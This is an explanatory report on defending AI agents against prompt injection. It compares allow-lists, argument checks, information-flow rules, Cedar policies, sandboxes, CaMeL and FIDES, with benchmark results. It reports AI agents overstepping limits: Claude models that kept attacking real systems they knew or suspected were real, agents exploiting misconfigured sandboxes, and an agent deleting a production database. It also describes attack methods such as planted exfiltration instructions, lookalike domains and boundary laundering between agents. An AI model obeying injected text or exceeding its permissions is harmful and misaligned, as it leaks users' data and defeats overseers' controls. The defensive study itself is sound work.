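Suppose the clerk's agent has read the invoices and proposes to send an email. A gateway between the agent and the mail server could apply any of four checks, each stricter than the one before.

A *tool allow-list* names the functions the agent may call. The clerk's agent needs to send mail, so the list includes the mail function, which the agent can also use to send out the ledger. The list would block an injected instruction to run a shell command, because it omits shell functions, which the agent doesn't need.

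An *argument check* also looks at the details of the call. It can require, for example, that every recipient have an address at company.example. Such checks are easy to get wrong. If the code tests only whether the address ends in "company.example", it also accepts "notcompany.example", which a stranger could register. If it tests only the first recipient, an attacker's address can be second. A careful check compares the exact domain of every recipient, but it still lets the agent send the ledger to anyone in the company.

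A task-bound capability narrows this to what the clerk asked for, one message to the finance address. The software must take that address from the clerk's request or a fixed template before the agent opens any invoices, so that no invoice can influence the address. The capability rules out other recipients and further messages but does not restrict what the message contains.

An information-flow rule covers the contents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data with the people who may read it. Data made from two sources gets only the readers that both sources share. Suppose the clerk, the finance staff and an outside bookkeeper may read the invoices, but the bookkeeper may not read the ledger. For a message that draws on both,

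readers(message) = readers(invoices) ∩ readers(ledger) = {clerk, finance staff}

The gateway allows the message only if everyone who will receive it is in this set. If the bookkeeper also has access to the finance mailbox, the gateway refuses to send the ledger there. Copying the ledger into a file called "invoice summary" makes no difference, because the copied data keeps its label.

The table shows what happens when the gateway adds each check to the previous ones.

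| Proposed email | Tool allow-list | With argument check | With task-bound capability | With information-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total to finance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ledger to an outside address | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ledger to a colleague in sales | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Ledger to finance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
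| Wrong invoice total to finance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The wrong total passes all four because it is an in-policy harm: the rules restrict where data goes, not whether the arithmetic is right.

### Writing the rules down

Companies can write such rules in a policy language and have a policy engine apply them. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, could express the capability and the information-flow rule like this:

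```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Mailbox::"finance"
)
when {
  context.task == "weekly-invoice-total" &&
  context.messagesSent == 0
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.contentReaders.containsAll(context.mailboxReaders)
};
```

Cedar denies requests by default, so the policy only has to mention the finance address. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so someone who later adds a broad permission to send mail cannot accidentally release the ledger to people who are not allowed to read it.

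The engine does not count messages or trace data, so the gateway must supply those facts. It must take them from its own records, because an agent under an attacker's influence could supply false ones. Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate, so if the gateway omitted `contentReaders`, the prohibition would not apply but the permission still would. Developers can catch most such mistakes by having Cedar check the policy and the requests against a declared format.

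Permissions also have to survive when an agent splits a task into smaller ones or passes part of it to another agent. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) compute the permissions of each derived task from those of its parent, the tool and the organisation:

allowed(derived task) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(derived task) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

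Intersection can only remove permissions and union can only add prohibitions, so no chain of derived tasks can gain access that the original request lacked. If the clerk's request allows mail only to finance, a specialised mail agent working on that request can write only to finance, even if it can normally write to anyone.

Rajagopalan and Rao also have agents sign each instruction cryptographically. A signature proves which agent issued an instruction, but an agent that has obeyed a poisoned invoice can still sign its next instruction, so limiting the damage depends on the shrinking permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao claim to detect 100% of representative attacks in six categories with no false positives, but Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the platform they use, so the claim needs an independent test.

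### Closing the other routes

Checks on tool calls fail Anderson's first condition if the agent can act without making a tool call. For example, if the clerk's agent can run scripts, a short script could connect directly to an outside mail server and send mail without the gateway ever receiving a request.

A *sandbox* closes many of these routes. It is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits which files a program can open and which operations it can perform. These limits also apply to any program the agent starts inside the sandbox. If the sandbox contains the invoice folder but not the ledger, no instruction in an invoice can make the agent read the ledger. The company could also give the agent a copy of the folder and keep the originals outside. Then, if the agent took "tidy" to mean deleting every invoice in its copy, the clerk would lose only the time needed to make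 another copy.

Network limits control where programs in the sandbox can send data. They usually block all outgoing connections except those to listed services. Each listed service should be checked, because an attacker could send data out through one that accepts uploads from anybody, such as a public file-sharing site. Limiting the agent to the company's own account on such a service is safer than allowing the whole site.

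An agent that can read a credential, such as a password in a file it can open, can leak it or use it outside the gateway, whatever the written policy allows. The company can instead keep the password in a separate program that adds it to each request after the policy engine approves the request, so the agent never receives the password. The account behind the password should also have few rights. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, the database will refuse a deletion even if the request bypasses the gateway.

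### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything

These controls limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but within those limits an invoice can still steer it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the invoice task, the steps would be:

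1. A *privileged model* receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the invoices in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the invoices and returns only what the program asks for, such as a list of amounts.
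4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call and the tags on its arguments, then allows or refuses it.

The program for the first half of the clerk's request might be:

```
invoices = read_files("invoices/this_week")
amounts  = quarantined_model("List the amounts due", invoices, numbers)
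send_email("finance@company.example", sum(amounts))
```

An instruction hidden in an invoice to mail out the ledger reaches only the quarantined model, which has no mail tool and must return numbers. The program has no step that opens the ledger, and the invoice's text can't add one. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return a wrong amount.

Fixing the steps is not enough when outsiders can influence the values used in them. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. An attacker cannot add a step, but can post a false address for Bob in the channel. The program would then run as written and send the message to the attacker. A policy can prevent this because the tags record that the address came from a channel where outsiders can post.

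Someone still has to decide which arguments need a trusted source. Costa and colleagues suggest a rule for messages that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted content, such as web search results. This suits a confidential message. An example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead requires a trusted subject and body but lets the address come from an untrusted email, which suits a fixed reply to whoever wrote in. CaMeL would enforce either rule, even where it was the wrong choice.

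### FIDES labels data as the agent works

CaMeL's program can branch on what it finds, but it cannot take steps that the privileged model did not anticipate. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

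When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it without seeing the contents. If the planner opens the variable, FIDES treats everything it proposes from then on as untrusted, because the contents might have influenced those proposals.

A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call, using two basic rules. The *trusted action* rule allows a call only if the planner chose it without having seen untrusted data. The *permitted flow* rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the trusted action rule to calls with serious consequences, but a call that sends data out can satisfy either rule.

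Suppose the planner opens the poisoned invoice and then proposes to mail the ledger to the attacker. Under that policy, the call violates both rules, because the planner has read untrusted text and the attacker is not among the ledger's readers. The planner can still email the invoice total to finance, whose staff may read the invoices. The engine would block an attempt to delete the invoices, because deletion has serious consequences and the planner has read untrusted text.

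Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and a policy may let the planner see that answer without losing its trusted status. For example, the planner could ask whether an invoice is disputed and, if so, leave it out of the total. A supplier could still make the answer wrong, but could not fit an instruction into it.

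FIDES does not track everything an agent reveals. If the agent emails finance only when the ledger shows a loss, anyone who notices the email learns about the loss, even if the message contains nothing from the ledger. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

### What these designs cost

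Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The figures are from 2025, and later tests suggest that the drop in performance varies greatly with the task and the model.

FIDES cost more on the same benchmark, at least with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that comparison is with a basic agent under the same policy checks. Averaging their results equally over the four kinds of task gives a fuller picture:

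| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84% | 152 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 0 |

The injection counts leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged or that the policy deliberately allowed. The policy checks alone stopped the attacks. The variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. This gain was larger with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, which completed 16% more tasks under FIDES than under the basic agent with checks.

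Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing systems against an agent that can do anything unsupervised, since many real agents ask a person to approve consequential actions. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that had to ask for approval every time finished 24.3% of tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia. Prudentia gives the planner the applicable rules so that the planner can avoid steps the engine would refuse.

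CaMeL does much worse on benchmarks whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds. When Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, it completed no tasks with any model they tried, although the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed nearly half. One task in that benchmark is to follow instructions that John has sent by email. CaMeL writes its program before the email is opened, so the program cannot contain John's steps.

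Newer models still complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, but the loss is smaller. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

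### Instructions that cross from one agent to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to each other, even if every agent uses it. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

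The first two agents kept the database text out of their privileged models, as designed. The coordinator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. The clerk's agent would have the same weakness if it passed invoice text to a separate mail agent as part of a request.

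The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data. In tests on 949 injected tasks for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

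The few attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents all used boundary laundering, and they succeeded only on two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, which the researchers attribute partly to the attacks in the benchmark. They also switched off CaMeL's policies on data, so the test measured whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, not whether one could corrupt the values in it.

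Another extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Because the plan is a program, software can list the paths it might take and test a rule on each. For the invoice folder, the rule might be:

on every path, at every step: the agent deletes an invoice ⇒ it has already made a backup

If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as every open incident ticket being closed. A check that examines only one call at a time cannot enforce this, because no single call breaks the rule. The checker assumes that loops might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

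### Testing four monitors against the same attacks

Few studies compare rules of different strictness with detection on the same tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues did so with 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, including ones for sending email, deleting files and changing the settings of industrial equipment. A separate program checked, independently of the defences, whether the user's request authorised each action that ran.

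Researchers built four monitors: a tool allow-list, simple argument checks, hardened argument checks, and task-bound capabilities combined with a rule against sending out confidential data. They first tested each monitor on 33 harmful tool calls, with no language model involved. The calls used tricks such as lookalike domains, extra recipients and file paths that lead outside a permitted folder.

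They then ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, testing each in 156 attack episodes per defence. One of the other defences combined *spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, with a detector that used the same model to classify the text.

| Defence | Harmful calls admitted, out of 33 | Attacks carried out, smaller model | Attacks carried out, larger model |
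|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Capabilities and confidentiality rule | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Spotlighting and detector | – | 10% | 0% |

On the larger model, the detector did better than the strictest monitor, but nobody tried to adapt the attacks to the detector. Nasr and co-authors' results against 12 earlier defences are a reason not to assume that the 0% would hold if someone did.

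The strictest monitor failed in two episodes on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. All 14 were in one task, where the agent was allowed to write a status report and the injected text told it to write a false one. If the episodes were spread evenly across tasks, the larger model had 12 episodes of this task and wrote the false report in all of them. Checking the file name or the tool more carefully would not have stopped this, since both were correct. Someone reading the policy could have predicted this weakness before any test, but could not have predicted a detector's mistakes that way.

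Hardening the argument checks cut the number of harmful calls admitted from 18 to six, but it made almost no difference with real models, which repeated the attacker's arguments as given and did not try rewriting them. An attacker who experiments with the wording of a call would benefit much more from a careless check.

The strictest monitor also prevented overreach. With no attack and no defence, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of runs and completed 50% of its tasks. With the monitor, it took none and completed 71%, apparently because refusals kept it on task. With spotlighting and the detector, it still took unauthorised actions in 31% of runs, since there was no injected text to detect. The larger model took no unauthorised actions of this kind under any defence.

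The study's results for more determined attackers come from simulation. The tools and monitors were real code, but a formula decided whether the model obeyed the attacker. The formula assumed that prompts and detectors grow weaker with each attempt. Under it, an attacker with 25 attempts beat them in 100% of campaigns and beat the strictest monitor in 8%. The study's measurements on the smaller model contradicted the shape of the formula, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about real detectors.

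The simulated result for a fully compromised model depends less on that formula, because the simulation assumes that such a model always obeys the attacker. In this case, the strictest monitor let some unauthorised action through in 23% of episodes, but it let through no severe actions, such as changing an equipment setting or leaking confidential data.

These results probably overstate how well the strictest monitor would work in production. Its permissions came from the same list that the judging program used to decide what was authorised, so it had a nearly perfect policy. A company would have to write that list itself. The researchers also wrote all 13 tasks, and they did not test any large commercial model.

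### The guarantee and its conditions

A reference monitor's guarantee can be stated exactly. If *P*(*s*) is the set of actions that the policy permits in state *s*, then for every output the model could produce,

actions that run in state *s* ⊆ *P*(*s*)

A fixed rule enforced outside the model defines the set of permitted actions without relying on probabilities or assumptions about the model. A cleverer prompt injection or a weaker model may change how often the agent takes a permitted action, but cannot add an action to the set. In tests with Qwen models, the strictest monitor's failure rate was about six times higher with the larger model, but both models failed on the same permitted task.

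The guarantee is useful only if the policy, the monitor and the tools are all correct. The policy must permit nothing the company would regret. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of a compromised model, average harm under the strictest monitor rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing. The monitor must apply the policy correctly on every route, which the simple argument checks did not do. Each tool must do only what its name and arguments indicate. Wu and colleagues describe a build-cleaning command that deletes source code in some projects, and a rule that permits cleaning would allow it.

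Rules based on where data came from also need accurate labels. Ma and colleagues' system relies on the platform to record each item's origin in a way that outsiders cannot forge. It also requires that no outsider can write to the fields it treats as the user's own records. If a supplier could edit the company's list of bank details, a payment rule that relies on the list would send money to whatever account the supplier chose.

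CaMeL and FIDES also guarantee that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's consequential actions, except through the narrow answers that a policy allows. This protects against the attacker's invoice but not against the planner's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues list the user, the planning model and the tools among the parts their system must trust. If the planner takes "tidy" to mean "delete" before it has opened any invoices, the delete call satisfies the trusted action rule, and the invoices are safe only if another rule forbids deleting them.

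None of these guarantees covers what the agent tells its user. Across two benchmarks, Ma and colleagues counted 51 attacks that succeeded against their system. In 23 of them, the agent recommended a hotel that the injected text promoted. Making the recommendation required no tool call, so the system had nothing to check.

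## What fixed rules miss and who has to write them

If the clerk's agent emails finance the wrong invoice total, a monitor that checks the tool, the recipient and the source of the data will let the message through. Critics of fixed rules object that the rules permit harms like this one, that data can leave by permitted routes, that somebody has to turn a company's wishes into rules, and that strict rules make agents less useful. These objections have some merit, but better rules address more of them than the critics acknowledge.

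### Harms that every rule permits

Whether a better rule would catch the wrong total depends on why the total is wrong. If the agent made an arithmetic error, a program can add up the amounts in the company's accounting system and hold any email that gives a different figure. Dubey's fixed program worked much the same way. If the agent included an invoice that finance disputes, the program can catch that too, if someone has marked it as disputed in the system. But if the only evidence of the dispute is a supplier's letter, a person or a model has to read it and decide how it affects the total.

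In *Bad Intent*, Rebholz describes a security review that removes the delete function from a database tool because it considers the function too risky. The tool can still update rows, so an attacker who controls the agent can make it overwrite every record instead. Rebholz calls fixed controls mandatory but insufficient, because "intent doesn't show up as an argument in a tool call." His company, Evoke Security, is building the intent monitoring he recommends.

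The reviewers in this example banned a function to prevent data loss, but a rule can address data loss directly. If the agent's job never requires it to change more than 20 records in a task, the gateway can refuse the twenty-first change. Overwriting a table of 50,000 records would then take 2,500 tasks. The limit has to cover the whole task, because an agent could get around a per-call limit by making more calls. The database can also keep the earlier version of every record, so that the company can restore what it loses. Neither measure helps if the attacker only wants to change one supplier's bank details.

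Rebholz compares fixed controls to a web firewall he once used against SQL injection. Each time he blocked a pattern, the attacker switched to another, while developers worked on a patch. The firewall filtered known bad text. Parameterised queries, the usual permanent fix for SQL injection, are also a fixed rule, so his story is a better argument against listing forbidden patterns than against rules in general.

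| Harmful action | Rule that could catch or limit it | What the rule does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds up the invoices wrongly | Recalculate the total from the accounting system | Whether the amounts in the system are right |
| The agent overwrites every record | Limit the changes per task and keep earlier versions | Whether the changes within the limit are right |
| The agent deletes invoices the clerk wanted | Hold deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days | Whether the clerk wanted them deleted |
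| The agent writes a misleading status report | Check any figures against their source | Whether the wording misleads |

A rule can catch a harmful action when the fact that makes it harmful is in a record that a program can look up. The recycle bin limits the damage even when no one knows what the clerk wanted, though it cannot recall an email. The misleading report is the harm that depends most on meaning, and it also defeated the strictest monitor in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests.

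### Data that leaves by a permitted route

In May 2026 Anthropic described two incidents in which data left by a route that its controls allowed. One was the red-team exercise in which an employee ran a malicious prompt and Claude sent credentials to an outside address. The other involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer. Cowork cannot function without Anthropic's online service, so the network rules let it connect there. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The rules allowed the upload because they checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

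Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places that Claude could contact. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a service gives the agent every function that the service offers, including uploads to strangers' accounts. The company replaced the old rule with a narrower one:

old rule: allow if destination = Anthropic's service

new rule: allow if destination = Anthropic's service **and** credential = the one issued to this session

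A rule has to run where the information it depends on is available. The new check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

A more exact rule therefore closed this route without requiring a judgment about anyone's purpose. The objection still has some force, because Anthropic's engineers did not foresee the problem and learned of it from someone else. They also report that the standard isolation software held up well across their products, but the proxy they had written themselves failed.

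Timing caused other failures. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project folder, so a malicious project's settings could take effect before the user agreed. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing such settings.

### Rules that are not in force

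A company can also believe a rule is being enforced when it isn't. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face compromise in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

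The ban on internet access existed only as a sentence in the prompt and an assumption at both companies. The sentence may have made things worse, because the models assumed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the incidents do not show how often those products would behave this way.

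Two other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in an active control. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, and nothing limited what the model could do there. Bhushan calls the OpenAI case a containment failure and the UK case an authority failure. Anthropic's tests had no containment, although everyone involved thought they did.

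The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything. For evaluations, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records after the fact. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, admits that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor runs live. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which can be false. A later review of its internal tests found more misconfigured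 sandboxes that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

The published explanation is still mostly Anthropic's own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was conducting a separate investigation, and Anthropic has since agreed to an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by the end of August it blamed both and said the models had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

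A company can check whether a rule works by attempting something the rule forbids. For example, before the clerk's agent starts work, a test program can use the agent's account to send a harmless message to an outside address that the company owns. If the message arrives, the rule against outside mail is not working, even if it is in the policy file. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and logging every attempt. The log would also show if an agent was testing which connections were blocked.

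### From a wish to a rule

Even when a rule is enforced, its wording limits how well it works. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies for AI systems by how precisely people can define them, from fuzzy to concrete, and by how firmly software can enforce them, from soft to hard. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement depends on a model and may fail.

| | Soft enforcement | Hard enforcement |
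|---|---|---|
| **Fuzzy policy** | Adjusting a model so that it flatters users less | No known mechanism |
| **Concrete policy** | Asking a model in its prompt not to delete the database | Access control on the database |

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, accepts soft enforcement for fuzzy policies because nothing better exists. She criticizes companies that have a concrete policy and could enforce it firmly, but ask a model to follow it instead. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions, as in Lemkin's case. She thinks a prompt can help an agent choose a sensible plan but does not enforce anything. She also describes an intermediate approach that breaks a complicated instruction into small steps that software can check and repeat if necessary.

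The framework helps a company choose how to enforce a policy once it has defined one. Defining the policy takes interpretation, which rules were supposed to avoid. Suppose the accounts department wants its agent not to lose anything that finance might need. Someone could turn this into "never delete an invoice less than seven years old", which a program can enforce. That person has decided that finance needs only invoices, and only for seven years. The rule protects useless duplicates but not a signed contract in the same folder.

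Baracaldo gives the example of a rule to remove social security numbers and names, which she classes as concrete and enforceable by pattern matching. A pattern can find most social security numbers because they have a fixed format. Names have no fixed format, so a program would need a list and would miss any name not on it. A deterministic program can therefore enforce one half of this rule much better than the other.

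Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo imagines an assistant with one policy that forbids sending email and another that requires alerting an emergency contact if a user may be about to harm themselves. Cedar would block the alert because its prohibitions override any permission. Hospitals have long handled such conflicts with "break-the-glass" exceptions, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is not theirs, but someone has to anticipate the emergency.

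### When a model writes the policy

Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models to write them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method that produces Cedar policies from an agent's system prompt, its tool descriptions and the company's written policies.

1. An ordinary program reads the tool descriptions and creates a *schema*, a list of the actions, objects and data types that a policy may mention.
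2. A language model, the *generator*, drafts a set of Cedar policies.
3. A *hard critic*, made up of Cedar's own checking tools, looks for syntax errors, names that are missing from the schema, rules that can never have any effect, and rules that contradict each other. It returns any errors to the generator, which has up to three more tries.
4. A *soft critic*, another language model, scores how well the draft matches the original instructions and suggests changes.
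5. A policy engine outside the agent enforces the finished policies. If the engine fails, it blocks the agent's actions.

The hard critic can prove that a policy is well formed, but not that it matches what the company intended. The soft critic checks for that match and, like any other classifier, has an error rate.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had already created an artificial safety policy of 88 rules for the benchmark and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues fed all 88 to their generator. They also had a model convert further restrictions that were in Hong and colleagues' code but not in the written policy. They then replayed recordings of earlier agent runs and counted how many the Cedar policies would have blocked.

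Their headline result is that the policies blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs that had got past the hand-written rules. They conclude that the generated policies cover much more of the written policy. In the other seven runs, the agent either refused the request itself or only looked up records. The results for ordinary tasks, with no attack, are less reassuring:

| Recorded runs on ordinary tasks | Blocked, among runs that tried to change a record | Blocked, among all other runs |
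|---|---|---|
| Agent with general-purpose web tools | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Agent with a specific tool for each operation | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| The same, with the hand-written rules | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

The right-hand column is the paper's totals minus its figures for runs with changes. These differences conflict with the paper's statement that the policies cannot block a run with no attempted change.

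The policies blocked almost every ordinary run that tried to change a record. A single rule against all changes would have scored 100% in the middle column. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate which patient it meant and to obtain confirmation before making a change. Both are reasonable rules for a hospital, but the runs were recorded, so the agent could not respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. The test therefore does not show how much work a live agent would have finished. Mondl and colleagues aimed to measure how much of the policy the rules enforced, not how useful the agent remained, and they give no false positive rate. They warn that developers tend to switch off protection that is too strict.

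All three researchers work for Sondera, which publishes the software they used to enforce the policies.

Having a model write the policy changes when mistakes happen and who can find them. Suppose the company's instructions allow the clerk's agent to "tidy the invoice folder once the total has gone to finance", and the generator drafts this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-assistant",
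  action in [Action::"move_file", Action::"delete_file"],
  resource in Folder::"invoices"
)
when { context.totalSent };
```

The generated policy treats deletion as part of "tidy". The hard critic would pass it because it is valid Cedar, uses real tools and contains no contradictions. The soft critic might interpret "tidy" the same way. But a manager who reviews the draft can see `delete_file` and remove it before the agent runs. The company can also write a few test requests with expected answers and check every new draft against them. For example, a request to delete an invoice after the total has gone should be refused.

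Unlike a classifier's judgement, a written policy doesn't change with the text of an invoice. But if the manager misses a mistake in the policy, the engine will apply it to every invoice in the folder, while a classifier might have stopped some of the resulting deletions.

An outsider can still influence the policy if they wrote something the generator reads, such as the description of another company's tool. Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change at any time after a customer has approved it. A company therefore has to review the policy again when the tools change, not just when its own instructions do.

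### Facts that a rule can look up

Some decisions seem to need judgement only because the policy engine lacks information. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete a document only if it belongs to the person the agent is working for. A permission attached to the agent's role cannot express this, so a company might have a model decide. But ownership is a matter of record. If the engine has the record, the condition is one line of Cedar:

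`resource.owner == context.actingFor`

In *relationship-based access control*, the company stores links such as "this user belongs to this team" and "this document belongs to this team", and the engine follows them to decide whether to allow access. WorkOS argues that most cases that supposedly need AI judgement can be handled this way.

The engine may also lack data about who delegated a task. Suppose the clerk's agent asks a records agent to delete a file. If the engine checks only the records agent's permissions, the clerk can delete anything that the records agent can. If the request also includes the clerk's identity, the engine can check the clerk's permissions too. WorkOS cites a draft internet standard for tokens that separately record who delegated a task and who is carrying it out. Bhushan wants each decision to depend also on the task and the whole chain of delegation, because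 a valid credential does not prove that a call matches what the person asked for.

In the invoice folder example, better data would show whether the clerk is allowed to delete the files, but not whether the clerk wanted them deleted. WorkOS concedes that fixed rules still miss some cases, such as an action that satisfies every rule but defeats the purpose of the task. It also mentions refunds, where a $500 limit is easy to enforce but someone still has to interpret a customer's request written in ordinary language.

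WorkOS sells access-control software, and it doesn't count how many cases better data would resolve. Its argument is still a useful check on vendors of intent detection. Before a company pays for a model to judge whether an action is appropriate, it can list the facts a careful employee would look up and see whether the policy engine could look them up too.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

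The last objection is that strict rules stop agents from finishing their work. Kolluri and colleagues, whose point of comparison is an agent that needs a person's approval, argue that rules also bring a benefit. A rule that can establish that an action is safe saves that person an interruption. Their paper, from February 2026, therefore counts the approvals as well as the completed tasks:

human-in-the-loop load = total approvals needed across all completed tasks

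TCR@*k* = tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals each ÷ all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate. If an agent completes four tasks out of five, and those four need 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals, its load is 4. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60%, and with unlimited approvals it completes 80%.

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asked for approval of every consequential action. The others asked only when an action broke the information-flow rules. With GPT-5 as the model, the results were:

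| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with information-flow rules | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The totals are averages over repeated runs. Prudentia needed about nine approvals per 100 completed tasks, compared with about 74 for the basic agent, and it completed more tasks. Part of the reduction comes from letting the user endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The risk is that the user overlooks a planted instruction in the same email and endorses it too.

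These gains depend on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, fewer than FIDES at 50.3%. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed 61.4% and FIDES 56.3%, both below the basic agent's 72.2%. Planning around the rules seems to require a fairly capable model.

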